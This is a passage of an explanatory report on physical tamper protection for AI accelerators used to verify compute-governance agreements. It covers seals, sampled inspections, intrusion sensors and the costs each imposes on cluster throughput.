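# Tamper protection for AI accelerators and its cost in throughput

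## What tamper protection is for, and what an AI accelerator needs to run at full speed

Tamper protection means physical measures that keep people from secretly altering a device or reading what is inside it. Engineers have developed it over decades, mostly for smart cards and for hardware security modules (HSMs), the small sealed computers that banks and other institutions use to guard cryptographic keys. Researchers in AI governance now want the same protection for AI accelerators (the processors that train and run large AI models) and their attached memory. Their proposals would let a government or a treaty partner check where these chips are and what they compute, or limit what they can compute. These proposals all fail if the chips' owner can open the hardware and change it unnoticed.

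An AI accelerator has little in common with a smart card. Much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes, whereas AI hardware draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz clock speeds and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. A sealed box suits an accelerator much less well than a device that does little computation and stays cool, because heat has to get out and enormous amounts of data have to get in and out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the conflict between tamper protection and the performance demands of high-end accelerators among the field's unsolved questions. It identifies cooling and the fast connections between chips as the obstacles, since both must link the inside of the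 enclosure to the outside, and adds that a solution also has to be affordable and work at scale.

### Resistant, evident, responsive

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant hardware as protection that raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. A bicycle lock similarly stops a thief with pliers but not one with an angle grinder.

Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector tell afterwards that someone interfered with it, but it need not prevent the interference. Similarly, a shopper can tell from the raised button on a jam jar's lid that the vacuum is gone.

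Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and responds immediately, like a cash box that sprays ink on banknotes when a robber forces the lid. In electronics, the usual response is zeroization, the automatic erasure of keys and other secrets, and a harsher one is to disable the chip permanently.

Tamper evidence requires someone to inspect the hardware in person. Tamper response does not, but its sensors generally need power at all times, including during storage and transport, and it can be triggered by mistake. No current enclosure is truly "tamper-proof", though the term appears in the literature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that nation states can likely defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

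### The owner as attacker

Chip security usually protects a user against outsiders. In AI governance, the attacker may instead be the party that bought the accelerator, keeps it in its own building and employs the technicians. Such an attacker has months of undisturbed access and can buy more chips to practise on. It may also have a strong motive, because a company or state that secretly evades a limit its rivals respect may gain a commercial or military lead.

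This attacker would benefit most from obtaining the chip's private key, a long secret number. Proposals for verification rely on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The chip uses its private key to compute a signature for each statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine.

Location checks depend on the same secret key. In a 2025 Transformer article, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described a popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds has come from at most 1,500 kilometres away.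 But the answer can come from wherever the key is, so the check locates the chip only if the key has never left it. Once an owner has copied the key, another computer can answer in place of the chip, and the signature on its false report will look valid.

Reports about workloads also require a trusted component to observe the work. Petrie and Aarne propose a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor placed beside the accelerator to check or limit what it does. It would collect measurements such as memory contents, network traffic or power draw, and compare them with an agreed rule, for example a ceiling on the computation that goes into one model. It would then sign a certificate of compliance, without the developer having to hand over the model or its data. The guarantee processor could sit on the accelerator's own silicon, on the circuit board, or in an existing part such as the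 network card. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could double-check the work of one of the chip's 192 identical processing blocks at a time.

In Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the guarantee processor can also block the accelerator, for instance when the owner has not installed a firmware update due every three months. All of this assumes an enclosure around both processors, because an owner who can reach the wiring between them may be able to feed the guarantee processor false measurements, which even good software could do little to correct.

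### How hard the attacker will try

The protection needed depends on how much the owner will spend on tampering and whether the owner minds getting caught. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers distinguished three settings on this basis in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner spends little on attacks and very much wants to avoid discovery. One example is a cloud company under domestic regulation, which could lose its licence and whose employees might report an attack. Tamper-resistant hardware already on sale may be enough in this setting. Petrie and Aarne think that attestation software built on existing chip features could suffice for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide.

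A covertly adversarial owner, such as a state that cheats on an agreement it has signed, will spend substantial sums but wants to avoid getting caught. Tamper evidence suits this case because the inspector does not have to stop the attack, or even learn of it quickly, so long as nobody could tamper with a large number of accelerators unnoticed. CNAS also considers tamper-evident chips potentially sufficient, provided that occasional physical inspections are possible. Inspections are essential because a seal offers no protection if no inspector may examine it.

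An openly adversarial owner, such as a state that has decided to leave an agreement or a smuggler whose chips no inspector can reach, will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out. Evidence of tampering is of little use against such an owner, because the altered chips will already be running by the time somebody sees it, so the hardware has to be tamper-responsive. Where the aim is to limit future use, Petrie and Aarne want the response to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker can bypass the guarantee processor or extract its keys. For claims about past use, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure enough.

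### What protects accelerators in late 2026

Current practice is well behind these proposals, and the political debate is now about where chips are located. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of their chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator), and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool assesses location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

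Fleet Intelligence is a software service that Nvidia introduced for general use in May 2026. As Nvidia described it, a program on the host computer obtains measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates held on the device, and sends them to a verification service. That service compares them with the values expected of untampered firmware, daily or on demand. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this attestation; older Hopper chips get only the monitoring. The comparison can expose altered firmware, but it does not detect whether someone has opened the package, and it can be trusted only as long as the keys on the device stay secret.

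Congress is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard. Such a rule gives some owners a reason to tamper with their chips, and a tracking mechanism does not by itself make tampering harder.

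Confidential computing is the nearest thing to a commercial defence against a machine's operator. It uses hardware features to isolate and encrypt a workload so that the operator cannot read it. But its threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to withstand, largely excludes physical attacks. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) states that current trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated areas of a processor on which confidential computing relies, are not secure against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne observed in April 2025 that Nvidia's implementation did not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering. A year earlier, CNAS had written more generally that manufacturers do not typically design these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker who possesses the hardware.

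### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator's main component is its processor, one or more pieces of silicon filled with circuits that multiply matrices. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same package and hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect the accelerators in one server or rack and are fast enough to split a single model across them. The slower scale-out network connects servers and racks into a cluster, and an accelerator reaches it through a network interface card.

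Bandwidth falls steeply with distance from the processor. Petrie and Aarne give figures for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip that can perform up to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. The last column below is that peak rate divided by the bandwidth of each path.

| Path | Bandwidth of an H100 | Operations possible per byte moved |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to HBM | about 3,000 GB/s | 660 |
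| Scale-up link (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 2,200 |
| Connection towards the scale-out network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | about 15,500 |

A computation that performs fewer operations per byte than the last column shows will leave the processor waiting for data. A protective measure that acts closer to the processor has to handle more traffic without slowing that traffic down.

Nvidia has followed the H100 with Blackwell and now sells Vera Rubin, so the table is a guide to proportions, not to the load that an enclosure for the newest accelerators must carry. Newer chips also use more power. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one Blackwell B200 at up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric room heater. When they wrote, most data centres still cooled their chips with fans, but Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, requires liquid cooling brought directly to each chip. Liquid-cooled trays are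 thinner, so more accelerators fit in a rack, and the shorter cables between them reduce delay and cost.

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, each accelerator processes its own share of a batch of examples, and then the accelerators combine their results. None of them starts the next step until this exchange is complete, so one slow accelerator delays all the others. One that stops can halt thousands until operators replace it and restart from the last saved state. If each accelerator has a fault once every ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have nearly three faults a day. Failures are less disruptive during inference, when a finished model is running for its users, because a failure usually stops only the group of accelerators that share one copy of the model.

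### Four ways to lose throughput

Throughput means the useful AI work a whole cluster does per unit of time, including time lost to stoppages. Tamper protection can reduce it by making chips harder to cool, slowing data transfer, causing downtime, and taking power and space away from computing.

The temperature difference across a protective layer equals the heat flowing through it multiplied by the layer's thermal resistance, or ΔT = P × R. A layer with a resistance of 0.01 °C per watt adds a negligible 0.1 °C over a 10-watt security module, but 12 °C over a 1,200-watt accelerator. A chip that reaches its temperature limit has to run slower (thermal throttling), and in synchronous training this slows the other chips too.

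Losses on the data path arise at the security boundary, which encloses the hardware protected from physical access. Data must be encrypted outside this boundary. Encryption adds delay, and it also reduces bandwidth if the encryption circuits cannot keep up with the link. Nvidia left NVLink encryption out of its eight-GPU confidential mode for the H100 and H200 to improve performance. The amount of traffic that must be encrypted depends on where the boundary is. A boundary drawn tightly around the processor would leave HBM traffic outside, while one around a whole rack would leave only the scale-out network to encrypt.

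Downtime comes mainly from false tamper alarms and maintenance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a false alarm rate that looks negligible for one chip could cause real operational trouble in a cluster of thousands. Accelerators also break down in normal use, and a technician who isn't allowed to open the enclosure can't replace the faulty part.

The protection itself also uses resources. Encryption circuits take up silicon, sensors need power, and pumps or fans have to work harder to push coolant through an obstructed path. In a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, this leaves less power for computing. A thicker enclosure also means fewer accelerators in each rack and longer cables between them.

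A sensor that monitors the enclosure wall has almost no direct effect on throughput because no model data passes through it. Its detection latency, the time between the start of an intrusion and the system recognising it, matters mainly for security, because the alarm has to come before the attacker reaches the keys. A latency of a second instead of a millisecond may make the sensor useless against a fast attack without slowing a training run.

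### How much loss is tolerable

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation requires the protection, and 20% if there is high-level buy-in. They present no survey or market data to support these numbers, and a developer in a close race might reject an increase well below 5%. The estimates are still useful for distinguishing a protection that companies might adopt voluntarily from one that only a government could impose.

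The 5% and 20% limits are in money, so lost throughput has to be converted to a cost. If protection raises the total cost of a cluster by a fraction *h* and lowers its throughput by a fraction *f*, the cost of each unit of work rises by (1 + *h*)/(1 − *f*) − 1. If protection adds no spending, the 5% limit corresponds to a throughput loss of 4.8%, and the 20% limit to a loss of 16.7%. O'Gara and colleagues mention more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training frontier systems. In a cluster of 100,000, a loss of 4.8% is equivalent to 4,800 idle accelerators.

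Small losses also add up. Suppose an enclosure adds 1% to the cost of a cluster, hotter chips run 2% slower, and false alarms and awkward repairs take away another 1% of working time. Each loss alone stays within the limit for typical scenarios, but together they raise the cost of each unit of work by 4.1%. By Petrie and Aarne's guess, developers would accept that increase only if regulation required it.

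## Seals, cameras and sampled inspection

The simplest way to protect an accelerator is for an inspector to seal the server or rack and return later to check whether anyone has opened it. This adds nothing to the chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has used metal seals since the 1960s. The agency reports that its inspectors verified 27,900 seals of various kinds in 2021.

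### How a seal works

A seal is useful only if the owner can't open the container without damaging the seal and can't replace the damaged seal with a copy. Tiny random irregularities make a seal hard to copy. The inspecting party records them at installation and compares the seal with that record at a later visit. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) points out that seal makers adopted this approach decades before physically unclonable functions, which turn random manufacturing variations into a secret key.

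The IAEA's traditional seal is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. A wire runs around the item, and the cap snaps onto a base, trapping the ends of the wire inside. According to IAEA's *Small device big effect*, the inspector checks the seal by examining the wire and the container, then cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the scratches and blobs of solder on its inner surfaces with the original record. A newer seal of aluminium and polycarbonate lets inspectors do the comparison on site with a handheld reader.

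The COBRA seal uses a loop of optical fibre with many cores. Closing the loop cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern unique to that seal. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and again at each visit. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the agency also has an electronic seal that sends pulses of light through a fibre loop at short intervals and stores the time and duration of every opening. Inspectors can read it remotely. Götte and Scheuermann note that its monitoring unit is in effect a small hardware security module, but all of these electronics are part of the seal rather than the sealed item.

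Petrie and Aarne think that nuclear seals and cameras could be fairly simple to adapt to accelerators. A passive seal draws no power, carries no data and can be fixed to a lid or rack door without obstructing the coolant, so it has almost no effect on throughput. However, the openings for air and cables are a weak point because a tool might fit through them without disturbing the seal, so inspectors have to examine the whole enclosure.

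Repairs are the main exception to the low running cost, because each one may break a seal. The faulty server then waits for an inspector, unless one is permanently on site. Electronic seals can avoid this wait. The IAEA lets operators detach and reattach them, and inspectors later compare the recorded openings with the operator's declared activities. A data-centre technician could likewise replace a part at once, but the record would show only how long the server was open, not what the technician did.

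### Cameras between inspections

The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, in tamper-indicating housings with their own batteries. They take still pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more, and software picks out movement for an inspector to review. Long intervals are enough where moving nuclear material requires a crane. A technician can remove a server much faster, so cameras in a data centre would need to take pictures more often.

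Other sensors can supplement seals and cameras. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could register tampering without revealing what the chips compute. None of these sensors slows the accelerators. But some measurements threaten the owner's secrets. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a GPU even when confidential computing is on, so the two sides would have to agree on how detailed the readings may be.

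If the cameras transmit their pictures, reviewers can detect tampering as soon as they check them, instead of months later. But a camera in the aisle cannot see inside a server, and technicians in a large cluster open servers every day for legitimate reasons. The pictures are probably most useful for choosing which servers to inspect.

### What an inspector can find

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a chip inspection in three steps. The inspector first compares the serial number with the one requested, which shows that the owner still has that chip and has not resold it. The inspector then reads the chip's activity logs and, finally, checks the parts that produce them for physical tampering. Inspectors can do this in the data centre, or the owner can remove the storage drives and ship the server to a neutral site. Shipping may suit an owner who does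 not want foreign inspectors in the building.

Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise rates detecting tampering as easy, provided that the chips are tamper-evident. Verifying the silicon itself is harder. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A laboratory can therefore look for signs that a package has been opened since it left the factory, but it cannot certify that the circuits inside were built as designed. Destroying a few chips to examine their circuits would establish little about the others.

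### The arithmetic of sampling

Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all of the world's millions of AI chips fully at short intervals. They would have inspectors check a data centre's hardware thoroughly once, and return for repairs, challenge inspections (visits that the other side demands) and random samples.

Suppose the owner has altered a fraction *a* of its accelerators, and inspectors choose *n* at random. Each choice misses the altered ones with probability 1 − *a*, so the chance of finding at least one is

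P ≈ 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

The formula holds if the sample is a small part of the stock and the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. The size of the cluster then hardly matters, so 300 inspections are about as likely to expose 1% tampering among a million accelerators as among 100,000. The table applies the formula to a cluster of 100,000, with a correction for the larger samples in the last column.

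| Altered accelerators | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | about 2,950 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% | about 25,900 |
| 1 (0.001%) | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Sampling thus deters an owner who needs to alter many chips, as breaking a limit on large-scale training usually requires. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of exposing a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end, if the owner has 100,000 H100s. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy about 4,000 of the chips for a year, requires only 60 inspections. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would occupy ten chips for a year and requires 24,300. Sampling would therefore require more inspections if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. Shavit assumes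 that every chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model it is training. Harack and colleagues point out that chips do not yet have this feature.

Sampled inspection offers very little protection when an attacker needs to alter only one device. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified component that lets an outsider into a protected group of accelerators, where they could reach large amounts of unencrypted data. Sampling is similarly weak against a thief who opens one server to copy a model. Extracting one chip's private key is a serious problem if the key unlocks a whole cluster, but a lesser one if it can only impersonate that chip, since one chip adds little to a large training run.

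A random sample also requires a complete list of chips, because chips that the owner never declared will not be in the sample, however large it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a data centre's electricity use with the amount its declared chips should use.

### Latency and downtime

Tamper evidence preserves throughput but delays detection. The inspecting party learns of an intrusion at the next inspection at the earliest. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per site. If inspectors check only a sample of chips, the delay also depends on how many rounds pass before the sample includes an altered chip. Inspectors who examine 300 chips every three months will probably detect tampering in the first round if 1%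 of the chips have been altered. If only 0.01% have been altered, detection would take an average of 34 rounds, or more than eight years.

Whether a delay in detecting tampering is acceptable depends on how quickly the owner can benefit from the tampering. Detection after three months may be soon enough to expose a year-long training run, but too late to stop someone from copying a model and keeping it.

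The inspection itself takes accelerators out of service. There seem to be no published measurements of how long, but the share of capacity lost is easy to estimate:

loss = (inspections per year × accelerators idled each time × days idle) / (accelerators owned × 365).

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators might undergo 1,200 inspections a year, in four rounds of 300. If each inspection idles an eight-accelerator server for a day, the cluster loses 0.03% of its annual throughput. Shipping the server to a neutral site and back might take a week, which raises the loss to 0.2%. If a whole rack of 72 accelerators has to sit idle for that week, the loss reaches 1.7%, and inspection alone uses up most of the 1 to 2% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept in typical scenarios. Inspecting single servers on site is therefore a much better choice for dense racks.

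Synchronous training could increase the loss of throughput, because removing one server interrupts the whole job. But an inspection, unlike a fault, can wait until the operator has saved the model's state and put a spare server in place. Giving the owner a few hours' notice should do little to weaken the inspection if a broken seal can't be restored in that time, but with weaker seals the owner could use the notice to hide tampering.

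Inspectors' time costs little by comparison. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the cluster in the example would need one or two. He calculates that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as powerful as an H100, to detect training runs of about 10²⁵ operations. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The loss of throughput is far greater when inspection doesn't give enough assurance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists inspectors and cameras among its verification methods. If the treaty's verification body judges the available methods insufficient, the owner must switch the hardware off.

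### Whether evidence is enough for a treaty

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaties should aim for tamper evidence like that of nuclear safeguards, rather than unbreakable hardware. A state with a specialised laboratory can probe or edit a single chip, but doing so to thousands would be economically implausible. The protection therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, but against states it only has to ensure that an attack leaves traces an inspector can later find.

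Timing strengthens this argument, because seals can go on accelerators that are already running. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, whereas computation meters built into chips still need research. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

The nuclear comparison has limits, several of which Ansari acknowledges. Chips do not emit radiation that could be detected at a border, and the nuclear regime took decades to build. Ansari also thinks states pose a more serious threat by inserting backdoors during design or manufacture than by attacking individual chips. A seal applied afterwards would protect such a backdoor along with the rest of the chip.

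Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found that most seals then in use were highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, although he thought better designs and better use could change this. He later wrote in *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions* that the IAEA does no meaningful background checks on its inspectors, who might help to defeat even well-designed seals and cameras.

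Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that a defeated seal does not by itself mean that the whole security programme has failed. Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. Whether someone could depends on how reliably they can restore the seals. If an owner opens 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators and every opened seal shows damage, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of exposing the scheme. If the owner restores 90% of the seals perfectly, only 100 show damage and the chance drops to 26%. If the owner restores 99%, it drops to 3%. Good seals therefore help more than extra inspectors, and a second seal of a different type is a cheap precaution. The IAEA typically uses its COBRA seals together with metal caps for this reason.

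Better seals do not help against an owner who no longer minds getting caught. Iran shows how inspection can break down without anyone secretly opening a container. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a possible bomb. In July 2025 it told Iran that a check of the country's declared stock was overdue. By September, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025), the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about that stock, meaning that there was a gap in its record of the material. Military attacks in June had complicated access, but Iran had stopped implementing its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal well before then. In November the IAEA (2025) was still urging Iran to let inspectors reach its uranium.

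A state that left an AI agreement could turn inspectors away in the same way. The other parties would know at once that something was wrong, and could respond with sanctions or by resuming their own training runs. But the state would keep its accelerators, and seals and cameras would not prevent it from running them at full speed.

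## Sensors that detect an intrusion: speed, sensitivity and power

Once an owner has turned the inspectors away, only tamper-responsive hardware can keep the accelerators from running, and that hardware depends on its sensors. Nearly all of these sensors measure a physical property of the enclosure, compare it with a reference taken while the enclosure was intact, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The choice of property largely determines how small an intrusion the sensor can detect, how long a reading takes, and how reliably it works despite heat and fans.

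### Resistance meshes

HSMs, card readers and cash machines often contain a security mesh so that they can erase their data when someone starts drilling through the case, as Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains. Usually, a small battery-powered circuit monitors the resistance of long tracks that wind back and forth across the enclosure wall. A cut track stops conducting, and a short circuit between neighbouring tracks lowers the resistance.

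The wider the tracks, the larger a hole can be without severing one. If tracks and gaps are equally wide, a drill three times that width must sever a track, according to *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019). The envelope around IBM's 4765, a cryptographic processor for servers, has tracks no more than 0.3 mm apart on its finest layer. Their layout varies from device to device, and opaque resin covers them. HP's Atalla module had tracks 1 mm wide. Most meshes in real devices have features of 0.5 mm or more, according to the talk *Tamper Sensing Meshes in the Wild* (jaseg, 2026). At 0.5 mm, only a hole about 1.5 mm wide or larger is certain to cut a track.

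Monitoring resistance is fast and takes very little power. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a circuit that chip designers can build into their own products, monitors up to 16 points. Thales specifies an alarm within 100 microseconds and a typical current below 4 microamperes, which corresponds to roughly 5 microwatts. It also specifies chip temperatures from −40 to 125 °C, but only for the circuit. A complete enclosure can have a narrower range, as with IBM's 4765 module, which IBM approved only for 10 to 35 °C.

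These meshes can miss subtle damage. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that an attacker who bridges a patch of 5 by 5 mm in a mesh of 100 by 100 mm changes its resistance by only 0.25%. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so warming a copper mesh by 0.6 °C has the same effect, and an enclosure around an accelerator may warm by tens of degrees between idling and full load. The same damage would change the resistance of a mesh over the lid of a rack server (about 45 by 76 cm) by less than 0.01%, or by 0.12% in the affected section if the designer divided the mesh into 16 sections. A plain resistance mesh can therefore reliably detect crude drilling into a server, but probably not careful work by a well-equipped owner.

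### Capacitive covers that produce a key

Immler and colleagues instead measure capacitance, the ability of two nearby conductors to store charge. Their cover is a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimetre thick, with 16 electrodes running one way and 16 the other. Each pair of electrodes, one from each direction, crosses about 1,800 times. A pair's total capacitance is about 50 picofarads, but manufacturing irregularities make it differ slightly between pairs. The circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite signals, which cancels the capacitance they have in common and leaves a difference of at most 0.13 picofarads. Much of the temperature drift shifts whole groups of readings equally, so subtracting the group's average removes that part.

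These differences form a physically unclonable function (PUF). At the factory, the device derives a key from 128 of them, encrypts its secrets with that key and then discards the key. It keeps only helper data, which correct for noise in later measurements. Each time the device starts, it measures the cover again and reconstructs the key. If someone has damaged the cover, the values no longer match and the secrets stay encrypted. The device needs no battery to run a sensor while it is off.

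After start-up, the same electrodes monitor the cover. The device compares each reading with the start-up values and the previous reading, and checks that the capacitance of every electrode pair is within 15% of the average. A simpler, faster test checks for cut or shorted tracks. The device needs this monitoring as well as the PUF because a key in use sits unencrypted in working memory, where a PUF alone would not protect it from someone who opens the running device.

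One pass over the cover takes 38 milliseconds. At start-up, the device averages the results of ten passes, which takes 384 milliseconds plus the time for error correction. Immler and colleagues estimate that reading all 16 receiving electrodes in parallel would shorten each pass to less than 5 milliseconds. Their prototype draws 0.6 watts.

In drilling experiments, a single 0.3 mm hole shifted at least 23 of the 128 values far enough to corrupt them. This destroys about 80 bits of the key, too many for an attacker to guess. Repairs reduced the damage, and after one especially careful repair only eight values were wrong. Immler and colleagues concede that an attacker could feasibly guess these, but the check on absolute capacitance would still have exposed the attempt. They also made that repair knowing the cover's actual values, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

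They measured 115 covers in a temperature-controlled room and ran separate tests between −20 and 60 °C. To tolerate changes in the environment, they had to sort the values into coarser steps, which reduced the information per value from 5.2 to about 4.2 bits, still plenty for a key. But they did not test the cover over a hot, running processor. The prototype measured only 14 by 14 cm, with 7.4 mm between the cover's surface and the circuit board, which might be enough for one chip package but is far too small for a server. A 2018 version wrapped the device in an envelope that required a customised manufacturing process, whereas an ordinary maker of flexible circuit boards can produce the 2019 cover. Götte and Scheuermann still consider the method limited by board area, component height and the cost of its analogue electronics.

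### Echoes from a damaged track

Time-domain reflectometry extracts more information from an ordinary mesh. The circuit sends a short electrical pulse into a track and records the echoes. Every bend or junction reflects part of the pulse, so an intact mesh has a characteristic series of echoes. A cut, a repair or the touch of a probe adds or alters an echo, and that echo's arrival time indicates how far along the track the change is. The circuit can therefore detect a repair even if it restores the track's total resistance.

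*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) describes a mesh-monitoring circuit built with less than €10 in components. It resolves time differences of less than 200 picoseconds, 25 times better than previous work. A signal on a circuit board travels about 3 cm in that time, which corresponds to 1.5 cm of track because the circuit measures echoes, which travel out and back. A simple classifier detected every attack they tried, including contact with an oscilloscope probe and microscopic soldering. The meshes were ordinary printed circuit boards, so a manufacturer would not need a special supplier.

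The experiments used about 120 test specimens, plugged one at a time into a measuring board on a laboratory bench. The software saved a series of measurements roughly every 30 seconds, but each series included calibration runs and a dozen sets of data, so this interval is a poor guide to how quickly a finished product would raise an alarm. The result is promising for accelerators mainly because of the price. The echoes may not stay stable on a large mesh around a hot server, since heat changes both the tracks and the insulation between them. *Security system for detecting tampering and thermal side channel attacks* describes a related design that sends radio pulses through a three-layer mesh and treats temperature changes at the mesh as a possible attack. An accelerator heats and cools with its workload, so that feature would have to be much less sensitive or switched off.

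### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to cover every part of the wall, but an anti-tamper radio monitors the whole interior. One antenna inside a metal case transmits, and another receives the signal after it has bounced off the walls and components. Anything that enters the case changes the pattern of reflections. The method needs no fragile foil, can protect existing servers, and allows an authorised technician to open the case and then record a new reference pattern.

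In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022) used a robot to insert metal needles through prepared holes. In an empty aluminium box, the radio detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. They then tested a working Dell server, 45 by 76 by 9 cm, for ten days with its fans running. They alternated its processors between idle and full load, which changed the processor temperature by more than 20 °C. Before the test, the system took 300 readings under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

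The radio detected a 1 mm needle, inserted 40 mm deep, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid any false alarm during the ten days. This is the best evidence so far that a sensor can protect a whole running server. But all 117 positions were in the part of the case the radio waves covered well. Other parts would need more antennas, and Staat and colleagues expect that the underside of the main circuit board would be hard to monitor without a redesign. They also kept the measuring instrument outside the case, where an attacker could reach it.

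The radio is slow. One reading takes about 250 milliseconds, and the system averages ten readings, so each result takes 2.5 seconds. Commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each need about 7 seconds and detected the needle at only 90 to 108 positions. Staat and colleagues did not optimise for speed and expect further engineering to shorten the readings.

Fans cause more trouble if the radio uses a narrower range of frequencies. The original system spans 7 GHz, which could interfere with other services and break radio spectrum rules. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, reduced this to 20 MHz with a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch individually. They used a needle 0.3 mm thick to test it in a desktop computer.

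| Setting of the reflectors | Fan and threshold | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | Fan on, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | Fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors removes most of the fan's influence, but the system still misses about a fifth of the insertions. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% per reading is also far too high, since at one reading a second it would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day. The zeros in the table come from setting the threshold just above the largest disturbance in the same set of measurements, so they do not predict how the system would behave over months.

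An attacker with an exact copy of the computer could work out how an intrusion will change the signal and transmit a second signal to cancel the change. The reflectors can also guard against this by switching between secret random settings, so that the attacker can't know which signal to send. In the experiments, this brought the share of undetected insertions during such attacks below 10% at the best frequencies.

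### A rotating mesh

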